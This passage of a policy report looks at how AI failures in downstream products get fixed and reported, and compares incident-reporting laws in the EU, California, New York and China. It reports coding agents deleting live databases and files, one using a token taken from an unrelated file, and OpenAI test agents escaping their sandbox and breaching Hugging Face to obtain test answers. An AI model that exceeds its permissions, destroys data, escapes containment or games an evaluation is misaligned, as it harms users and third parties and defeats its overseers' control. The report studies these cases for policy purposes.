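Companies downstream of the model developer made both repairs, but neither company was the deployer. Replit provided the application, while Railway, which had built neither the model nor the application, ran the service that the agent used. The deployers, SaaStr and PocketOS, could have kept independent backups, and PocketOS could have stored its token elsewhere, but those precautions would have protected only themselves and their customers.

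Model developers can also respond quickly by cutting off a customer's access to their models. OpenAI cut off FoloToy after the teddy bear tests without first having to work out which part of the toy was to blame. But a toy maker can switch to another supplier's model, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The fix is also crude. Cutting off the firm behind the discharge assistant would take the assistant away from hundreds of hospitals, including those where doctors catch every omission. Doctors would go back to writing the letters themselves, although they also forget to include allergies.

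A better model could help many products at once. If Anthropic trained Claude to ask before using a token it found in an unrelated file, customers of Cursor and of other products built on Claude would benefit. Crane expected to be told to use a better model, and said PocketOS was already running the best one on sale.

Deletions have continued with newer models. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The same model wiped a user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000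 files in under two minutes.

We can't tell from these stories whether newer models delete things less often, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and far more people now use such agents. But the stories show that agents need limited permissions even when the model is better. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so Anthropic could change the permissions as well as the model.

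A model developer cannot make some repairs. If the hospital's settings prevent the assistant from reading the allergy page, the hospital has to change them. If ward doctors sign letters without opening the record, only the hospital can require them to check it and give them time to do so. The developer could stop the harm by withdrawing its model, but the faulty setting would still be in place for the next model. So only the deployer can make some of the repairs that keep the product in use, though the developer can also stop the harm.

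The table lists the main fixes and who could make each.

| Fix | Who can make it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Model developer for the original model; modifier for its own fine-tuning | Doesn't reach copies that others have already downloaded |
| Filter on inputs or outputs | Model developer or cloud reseller on its own service; application provider in its product | Has to recognise the fault, which is hard when the fault is a missing line |
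| System prompt | Application provider | The model may not follow it |
| Permissions | Application provider, deployer, or the operator of a connected service such as Railway | Limits what an agent can do but doesn't correct a bad letter |
| Human check | Deployer; the application provider can build in an approval step | The checker needs the full record and enough time |
| Withdrawal | Model developer or reseller can end access; application provider can pull the product; deployer can stop using it | Users who were not at risk lose the product too; downloaded weights stay in use |

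## Why people who see a failure often do not report it

The software firm could fix the missing allergies with a few lines of code, but only if somebody tells it about them. The pharmacist who stopped the prescription knows that a letter was wrong, the ward may get a phone call about it, and the patient may have a rash. Any of them might not tell the firm. Few studies of AI failures ask such people why they kept quiet, so most of the evidence comes from companies and the people who build software for them.

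### What a report can cost

If a hospital records that its AI assistant left an allergy out of a letter and that its doctor signed it, the patient's lawyer could use that record against the hospital. Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* describes similar worries among AI companies. It draws on six working group sessions and a workshop about what companies record about their models after release, held by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies together with researchers and campaign groups. The companies worried that openness can bring legal scrutiny and show competitors how customers use a model. Participants also often complained of "finger-pointing", because nobody had agreed who should do what and each company could leave the work to another. These are participants' impressions, and nobody counted how often a lawyer stopped a report.

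The software firm also has to consider its other hospital customers, who may hear about the missing allergy if the firm reports it to the model developer. The firm can keep quiet and still treat its own customers responsibly, because copying the allergy list into every letter protects their patients just as well. But that fix doesn't protect patients at hospitals that use other firms' assistants, which may run on the same model and have the same fault.

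When a failure becomes public, companies often shift the blame to someone else. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that made significantly more errors in a hospital than its maker had advertised. The maker's spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice. After accusations that Sports Illustrated had run AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said the articles came from another company, which had given assurances that humans wrote them. Either statement could be true. As the swap test shows, a customer's settings can cause errors, so a company can shift the blame without lying.

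US investor law also gives companies a small incentive to stay silent. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that private investors can't sue over a pure omission under one of the main anti-fraud rules. But a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened may be misleading investors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has settled such charges with Facebook and others. Silence still carries some legal risk, because the SEC can act against omissions.

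Confidentiality can stop even a company that wants to report. The best evidence of the missing allergy is the patient's record alongside the draft letter, and the firm can't simply email those to a model developer. Pratt and Tanjaya point out that companies may need consent to share logs that contain personal data, and that their privacy promises to business customers may prevent them from saying how those customers use a model. A company that hosts a model may also lack a contract that allows it to pass on feedback. Still, the firm could report, without mentioning any patient, that the model tends to drop allergies from long records, so confidentiality better explains why reports are vague than why they are never sent.

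### No obvious place to send it

In the reporting chain that Pratt and Tanjaya describe, the hospital, as the user, would document the problem and tell the software firm that developed the application. The firm would check the report and pass it to the model developer, which may then have to investigate both the report and the model.

*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi et al., 2025) is the best study of people in that position. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users who seemed likely to build software on existing models. They interviewed the 13 who turned up and five people recruited through their own contacts, then dropped two unhelpful interviews, leaving 16 of about an hour each. Next, they surveyed 86 practitioners through an online panel, asking how often they did the things interviewees had described, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (a critical priority).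 Finally, they sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database by the kinds of failure the interviewees worried about.

Of the practices in the survey, collecting users' feedback about AI failures had the lowest average, 2.86, and ensuring data quality had the highest, 3.25. Among respondents, 12.8% never collected such feedback. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers often regard feedback as outside a software engineer's job. Several open-source developers said they released their software "as is" and rarely revisited what users wrote about it.

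The difference between first and last place is small, though, and most respondents did collect feedback. The researchers did not ask whether anyone forwards complaints to the developer of the underlying model. Only 9.3% of respondents described a safety-critical system, so a firm that sells to hospitals may well be more careful than this sample.

Other answers help explain why complaints might go no further. In the survey, 85% agreed that the lack of monitoring systems was a problem and 83% that they were short of staff. One interviewee wanted a dashboard that would show failures before users complained. Half of the interviewees relied on their suppliers of models, data or services to prevent failures. One said that many people choose Meta and "you don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Someone who trusts a supplier that much would probably look for the fault in their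 own prompt first, and if changing the prompt worked, they would have no reason to contact Meta.

The respondents also gave their lowest importance rating (still high, at 4.21 out of 5) to irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying too heavily on a model's output. But this kind of failure appeared in 30.9% of the incident database's cases. A doctor who signs a letter without checking it would belong in that category.

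Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assessed 13 model developers, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It found that they prioritize collecting feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns. The 13 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, according to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*.

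Security reporting is probably further along because software companies already had procedures for outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Some also pay for these reports through bug bounties. A hospital technician who found that a hidden instruction made the assistant reveal patient records would have a procedure to follow and perhaps a reward. A ward doctor with an incomplete letter would more likely find a general feedback form. Pratt and Tanjaya saw few incentives to give feedback other than bug bounties, and developers disclosed little about what they did with the feedback.

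Reporting has improved somewhat. In November 2024, Pratt and Tanjaya found no developer that systematically reported incidents to a third party. In 2026, Partnership on AI rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate for the leading developers and limited for the rest. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also found that companies are especially opaque about what happens after release, including how people use models and with what effects. Both assessments measure transparency, so a developer that handled doctors' complaints well in private would get little credit for it.

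### Does it count, and whose model was it?

A pharmacist who stops a dangerous prescription may see that as a normal part of the job rather than a near miss involving an AI system. Companies are also unsure what counts as an incident. Pratt and Tanjaya identified the meaning of "serious incident" as an open question. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, 79% agreed that interpreting risk policies was a challenge. One interviewee said a rule against using an "untrusted third-party library" did not make clear what "untrusted" meant, so the team sometimes had to decide for itself.

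The doubt is worse with a language model because small mistakes are normal. A doctor who finds a line missing from a letter can't tell whether the assistant leaves lines out of one letter in ten, which would be worth reporting, or so rarely that it looks like bad luck.

People may also not know whose model failed, and public records often don't even name the product's maker. Allmendinger and colleagues found no named provider or deployer in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents that involved malicious actors or misuse. This group is extreme because scammers don't disclose their tools, but it shows how much harm can become public without anyone identifying a company to question. Even someone who knows the model's name may leave out its version and access route, since few reporting forms ask for them.

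### What companies volunteer

Richards and colleagues studied how companies respond once an incident is public. In March 2025 the AI Incident Database held 962 incidents, and its editors had tagged 163 reports as responses to 48 of them. Under the database's definition, a response is a public, official statement from an organisation that allegedly developed or deployed the system, and it should be a direct and proactive acknowledgement. The researchers read the tagged reports and found that 97% did not meet this definition. Many contained reactions from victims or lawmakers, or comments that companies had made only because a journalist or regulator asked.

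Five reports did fit, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within 24 hours of its launch, and Google's statement about historically inaccurate images from Gemini. The companies promised to improve but did not say what they had learned or would do differently.

Richards and colleagues found no responses for language models that other businesses had built into their products, a group that includes the discharge assistant. This finding is limited because the editors began tagging responses only in 2023 and work mostly from English-language news. Replit and Railway, whose cases came later, both responded publicly within days, but the complaints in those cases came from company founders. Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, which would put a patient with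 a rash at a disadvantage.

Victims can attract attention without a company's help. After fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised meetings, the police investigated and lawmakers became involved. The database has 21 tagged responses to that case, although it does not name the AI's developer or deployer. The parents knew one another and knew what had happened, whereas patients harmed by incomplete letters from different hospitals would have no reason to meet.

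Allmendinger and colleagues searched US securities filings for companies' own reports of incidents. Companies registered with the SEC must use these filings to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, dating from January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used Claude models to sort the incidents and the relevant passages into 24 types of risk, and checked samples by hand. Three-quarters of the incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. The researchers could compare filings from before and after 1,901 of the incidents, because at least one company had an annual filing in force before the incident and another filing afterwards.

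The company reported the incident in its own filings in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%). Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. That share fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, so companies now warn investors about many more kinds of AI risk. But the warnings are often general. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about a chatbot that invented things in long conversations.

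Filings by companies that had only deployed a system already mentioned the risk in 24% of cases, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed the system and 58% for those that only provided it. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI. Providers can also change a system without telling the deployer.

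In the 58% figure, "provider" means the company that offers the finished system, so it isn't a figure for model developers. When the researchers also counted component suppliers, the share of incidents with an undisclosed type of risk rose only from 50.0% to 50.1%. But this added too few incidents, some of them involving the chipmaker NVIDIA, to show how open model developers are.

Tesla may account for part of the gap between providers and deployers in how often they disclosed a risk before an incident. It had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. Because a private driver doesn't count as a deployer, Tesla's crashes probably fall in the provider-only group and raise that group's average.

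More importantly, these figures cover only what companies told investors, not what they reported to regulators. A company could have told a health authority, its customers and the model developer everything about an incident and still be counted as not disclosing it. It might also have had no duty to tell investors, since one injury rarely matters to the finances of a very large company. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents. The 1.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often companies report incidents to anyone, but it suggests that investor filings will not provide a public record of AI harm.

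### Equal harm, unequal counts

Underreporting probably affects some products more than others, which makes them harder to compare. Suppose a model causes 1,000 harms a year through its developer's own app and another 1,000, equally serious, through products that run on downloaded weights. The percentages below are invented, and each gives the share of remaining cases that pass one of the four steps to a developer's report.

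| Step | Developer's own app | Products on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices the harm | 50%, leaving 500 | 40%, leaving 400 |
| Word of it reaches the model developer | 60%, leaving 300 | 10%, leaving 40 |
| Someone recognises the model's part in it | 80%, leaving 240 | 50%, leaving 20 |
| The event meets a reporting rule | 50%, leaving 120 | 50%, leaving 10 |

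The true harm is the same, but the developer reports 120 incidents from its app and 10 from the other products, so the app appears twelve times as harmful. The last percentage is equal in both columns because the harms are equally serious. The difference in reports comes from the first three percentages, mostly the second.

Suppose the application providers now set up a good channel to the model developer, so that 60% of the harms people notice are reported to it, as in the app. The 10 reports become 60. The annual figures show a sixfold rise even though there was no additional harm, and a journalist might reasonably ask what went wrong. Companies have one more reason not to make complaints easier, because they can expect to look more dangerous for a while if they do.

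Dividing the number of reports by the share of harms that get reported would give the number of harms, but nobody knows the real share. In this example, the share is 1% for the downloaded weights, so 10 reports stand for 1,000 harms. If the share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, the same 10 reports could stand for anywhere from 250 to 2,000 harms.

The calculation treats every harm as average. A death is much more likely than a rash to get through each step, so the two columns would probably be closer for the worst harms. Counts from one route can also be useful if reporting habits stay the same from year to year, because the missing share then matters less.

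It is hard to know whether public databases meet that condition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 233 recorded AI incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. More harm could explain this, but so could wider use of AI or more interest from journalists. The count also depends on how much work a few volunteers do. One prolific contributor to the AI Incident Database told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing interesting or they ran out of time.

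### How carmakers hear about crashes

Car crashes are an example of the same problem. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, which steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. The system must have been in use within 30 seconds of the crash, and the crash must have killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

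A carmaker can report only the crashes it knows about. Some cars automatically send crash data to the manufacturer, while others record little and send nothing. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and NHTSA warns that the manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. When NHTSA first published the crash reports, the most common source was data sent automatically by the car, and for driver assistance the second most common was consumer complaints.

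If two manufacturers' cars crash equally often, the one whose cars transmit more data will probably report more crashes and look worse. The totals also don't account for how many cars each manufacturer has on the road or how far people drive them. The manufacturers have those figures but don't have to include them in their reports.

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reports 236 crashes of Tesla cars with driver assistance in July 2026, the most in any month. Tesla's cars send data back to the company, so it would be unfair to compare that number with the total of a manufacturer that relies on customers to report crashes, but the crashes still happened. Four of them were fatal, and according to Lambert the public had never connected those four to Tesla's driver-assistance systems. The deaths were presumably already known, and the crash reports added that the system had been in use.

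Incidents should be easier to count for cars than for AI applications. An air bag deployment is easy to detect, and the manufacturer's name is on the car. When an AI application omits a patient's allergy, nothing signals the error, and the name of the company that trained the model may not appear on the product. If differences in data transmission can distort the crash figures, differences between access routes could distort AI incident counts much more.

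The crash rules once required several companies to report the same crash. According to a 2026 notice in the Federal Register, they now have to do so only if they have different information about it. The companies involved in the discharge assistant would usually have different information about a failure.

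## What reporting laws require of developers and deployers

A regulator orders US carmakers to report crashes. Laws that require similar reports about AI are mostly new, and they differ in which companies must report. The EU requires reports from deployers, application providers and the developers of the largest models. California and New York require them only from developers, and China mainly from whoever offers a service to the public. The table shows the main rules as of December 2026.

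| Rule | Who reports | What counts | What starts the clock | Time limit | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Identifying the incident | Immediately | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | Becoming aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in effect |
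| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Developers that signed the code | Serious incident | Learning that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Discovering the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
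| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that it occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2027 |
| China, generative AI measures | Provider of a service to the public | Illegal content or illegal use | Discovering it | Promptly | August 2023 |

### Incidents with high-risk systems in the EU

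The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and general-purpose models separately. A system is a finished product, such as the discharge assistant. The strictest rules for systems apply to those that are high-risk. A system is high-risk if it has a use that the Act lists as sensitive, such as triaging emergency patients or screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a medical device or similar product that needs an outside safety assessment, or a safety component of such a product.

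The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*). A near miss doesn't count, and a rash that is easily treated probably doesn't either. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a 2024 analysis, identifies the difficulty of applying this threshold consistently as a key problem.

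Suppose the discharge assistant is high-risk and the penicillin puts the patient in intensive care. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hospital must immediately tell the software firm, then any importer or distributor and the national authorities. If the hospital can't reach the firm, *Article 26* applies the provider's reporting rules to the hospital instead.

The firm then has its own duty to report to the authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, it must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the 15 days in the table. If the patient dies, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The firm can send an incomplete report first, so it doesn't have to finish a swap test before reporting. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any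 way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it could avoid this problem by running the test on a copy.

When the 15 days begin is less clear. Article 73 counts them from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. On a strict reading, if the hospital recognised the harm on 1 March and told the firm on 20 March, the firm could already be late. It would be more sensible to count each party's 15 days from when that party learned of the incident. The European Commission had until August 2025 to issue guidance on these duties, but it was still collecting comments on a draft that autumn.

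Nobody in this sequence has to tell the model developer about the incident. The hospital tells the firm and the authorities, and the firm tells the authorities. National authorities must then notify the Commission of every serious incident. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, so it could ask the model developer about the missing allergy, but Article 73 doesn't require it to.

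Reporting is more direct when one company makes both the model and the system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, generally requires such a company to report serious incidents with its high-risk systems directly to the AI Office. The exceptions include systems related to medical devices.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, a date the amendments did not change. But the amendments postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, along with the deployer's duties in Article 26, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and other regulated products. Until those rules start, Article 73 appears to cover no systems.

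A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the supplier can keep selling new copies of the old design. A discharge assistant first sold in 2026 might therefore never come under Article 73, although replacing its foundation model could count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

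The assistant might not be high-risk. Drafting discharge letters is not one of the listed uses, and a program that only summarises records may not be a medical device. Under the amendments, a system meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience doesn't perform a safety function, and a supplier could describe a drafting tool that way. But the definition of a safety component still includes parts whose failure endangers people's health, so that description wouldn't rule out high-risk status if the assistant were part of a regulated product.

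If the assistant is itself a medical device, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The allergic reaction would instead come under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to report serious incidents, including events that might have led to a death or a serious decline in someone's health. The pharmacist's near miss could therefore count under that regulation, though not under the AI Act. The manufacturer is again the software firm, and it reports to a national authority.

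### What the EU asks of model developers

The EU AI Act's reporting duty that applies directly to model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a reporting template and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

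The definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, so a model developer may have to report on products it has never seen. In the hospital case, OpenAI would have to report the patient's injury if it knew the injury was serious and its model was involved. Article 55 itself sets no time limit and doesn't specify how a developer should learn of incidents.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide that the Commission published in July 2025, supplies some of this detail. Under Commitment 9, developers that sign it commit to looking for serious incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also commit to telling modifiers, application providers, users and others about direct channels for reporting incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined.

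A developer that signed has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports describe the harm, the chain of events and the model's role, to the best of the developer's knowledge.

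These periods begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the software firm doesn't tell anyone, OpenAI's 15 days never start. Under the code, OpenAI should offer its customers a way to report, but they don't have to use it, because only model developers sign the code. The software firm is the company most likely to know about the injury, but it has no duty to tell OpenAI.

Article 55 does not cover smaller models. Training Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the fine-tuning experiments, took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. If the assistant ran on that model, Meta would have no duty to report the incident, even if the hospital told Meta about it.

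### When a modifier becomes a provider

The software firm would take over some of the model developer's duties only if its fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute, the threshold set by the Commission. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. If the firm fine-tuned one of them on 100,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each, and went through the letters three times, it would use 300 million tokens, or one fifty-thousandth of the original amount. It would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold.

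The firm's altered model therefore has no model provider of its own, even if the training caused the fault. The firm is still the provider of the assistant. Whether anyone reports the fault under the model rules depends on what the original developer learns.

Article 25 of the Act sets a separate rule for systems. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on or substantially modifies one that is already on the market, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that set up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors see first would become a provider in this way, even without fine-tuning the model, and would have to report serious incidents itself.

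Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a link between the provider and the model developer, but the information goes from the developer to the provider. The agreement could add a duty to report incidents to the developer, though Article 25 doesn't require one. In 2026, the European Union added fines for breaching the article's duties. Like most of the high-risk rules, the article will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

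### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act use nearly the same definitions, as Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* shows clause by clause. Both cover frontier developers, those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law firm summary *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (DWT, 2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers. The hospital and the software firm therefore have no duty to report under either law.

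The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

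A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in property damage or loss. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If the discharge assistant left out allergies and 60 patients died as a result, that wouldn't count, because leaving out an allergy is none of these.

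The laws extend to other companies' products when the harm is of a kind they cover. They define deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A developer could therefore have to report a billion-dollar cyberattack carried out by a customer's agent. However, harm from a model combined with other software counts only if the model materially contributed to it. The developer would have to establish this, perhaps without the customer's code or logs.

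New York's deadline is shorter than California's and harder to delay. Developers must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if they haven't finished investigating. But in both states the deadline depends on what the developer knows. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but the laws don't require them to collect incident reports from their customers.

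However, every frontier developer must publish a way for people to contact it when it releases a model. A ward doctor who knew which model the assistant used could write to its developer about the missing allergy. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, though the doctor's complaint would not meet the definition of one. In California, these reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. New York's office will have to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

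Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out discrimination, disinformation and environmental harm. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, although CalMatters says the law targets only companies with at least $500 million in revenue. That threshold does limit some duties. It also affects enforcement, because California and New York can fine only large developers for failing to report. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

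The public will see little of what developers report. New York exempts the reports from its public records law, and its office will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2028. Each report needs to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Developers don't have to identify the model's version, the application or the access route, so two reports about the same fault in different products might be hard to connect.

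### The sentence New York left out

Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to amend the RAISE Act when she signed its first version in December 2025. According to her memo, quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, a developer's report about a model that an unaffiliated third party has modified "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge" of the incident.

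That sentence from the memo is not law in New York, because the amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 do not contain it. The New York State Senate text of the bill, S8828, has no provision for reports about models that third parties have modified. The closest clause allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, but it doesn't address what a developer has to find out or report.

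The omission probably makes little difference to an honest developer. It can still say in the short description that it has never seen the altered weights, and it can amend the report if it learns more. The new office can also write more detailed rules. But the omitted sentence would have confirmed that a developer may have to report on a model that someone else has altered. The enacted duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and a developer might argue that a heavily fine-tuned copy is no longer one of its models. The definition of deployment weakens that argument because it includes releasing a model for modification.

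The two state laws may also face a federal challenge. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". His later National Policy Framework for AI called for federal law to override state rules on AI development. Neither document repeals a state law by itself, and California was still applying SB 53 in August 2026. New York's act allows its office to accept compliance with any equivalent federal reporting rules if developers send the state copies of their reports.

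### China's duties on service providers

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, place the main duties on service providers, meaning anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Both a chatbot company and the developer whose API it uses could therefore be service providers. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. If users break the law with the service, the provider must act against them, keep records and report it. Providers must also run a complaints channel and publish how long they take to respond.

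This brings the duty closer to the user than the American laws do, and the company whose name the user sees runs the complaints channel. But the measures were written mainly to control content. A discharge letter that omits an allergy contains nothing illegal, and a tool that only hospital staff use is probably not a service to the public. If the hospital offered the assistant to patients as an app, it or the software firm would have to handle their complaints, but neither would have to pass a complaint about a missing allergy to the model developer.

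### What developers have disclosed

The hardest case for these laws so far was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which did not involve a customer's product. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had confined them to a closed environment with the safeguards that normally block such work turned off. The agents, built partly on an unreleased model, escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED.

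Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had already gone to the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach.

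ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. By that account, OpenAI learned of the breach from Hugging Face's public post, several days after the agents got out. A legal reporting deadline that ran from discovery would have started only with that post, even though OpenAI had been running the agents itself.

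No such deadline applied in California. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind or scale that the breach didn't cause. The fourth requires deception of the developer, but the agents may have deceived OpenAI or may just have used every available means to finish the task. The behavior must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it. That condition was arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to satisfy was a materially higher catastrophic risk, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

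They wrote in July that the answer was uncertain. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. New York's act was not yet in force, but its definition would have raised the same doubts.

EU law may have covered more of the incident, because the Code of Practice sets a separate five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that limit applied and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 16 July, it had until 21 July, the day of its public announcement, to report it. But the breach would have been reportable only if it caused one of the harms in the Act's definition, such as serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental-rights duties, and the published facts don't show whether it did.

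The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and that none of the cases triggered California's law. OpenAI has since asked the state for stricter rules. The disclosures show that developers sometimes publish embarrassing events when the law doesn't require it. They are weak evidence about what developers would report from customers' products, because OpenAI could examine its own agents' records once it knew there was a problem, and another company had already made the attack public.

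Developers would have had little to report under the American laws in the downstream cases described earlier. Nobody has reported an injury from the Kumma bear, and explicit conversation with a child is not a catastrophic risk as the laws define it. Replit's and PocketOS's deleted databases come somewhat closer to qualifying, because New York counts intangible as well as physical property. But the loss had to exceed a billion dollars, and both companies' customers got their data back.

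## Whether reports by developers alone are enough

Lawmakers who want reports on cases like the talking bear and the deleted databases could require developers to look harder for incidents. They could also extend the reporting duty to modifiers, application providers and deployers, or set up channels for users, victims and researchers to report directly to an outside body. There are serious arguments for each option, and several proposals combine them.

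### The case for relying on developers

A regulator could contact every frontier developer, but not all of their thousands of business customers. Developers can afford specialists who reproduce a fault and retrain the model, while a ten-person software firm might have to pay a lawyer to decide whether a rash counts as a serious incident. Developers may also recognise a pattern in faulty letters from 300 hospitals that no single hospital could.

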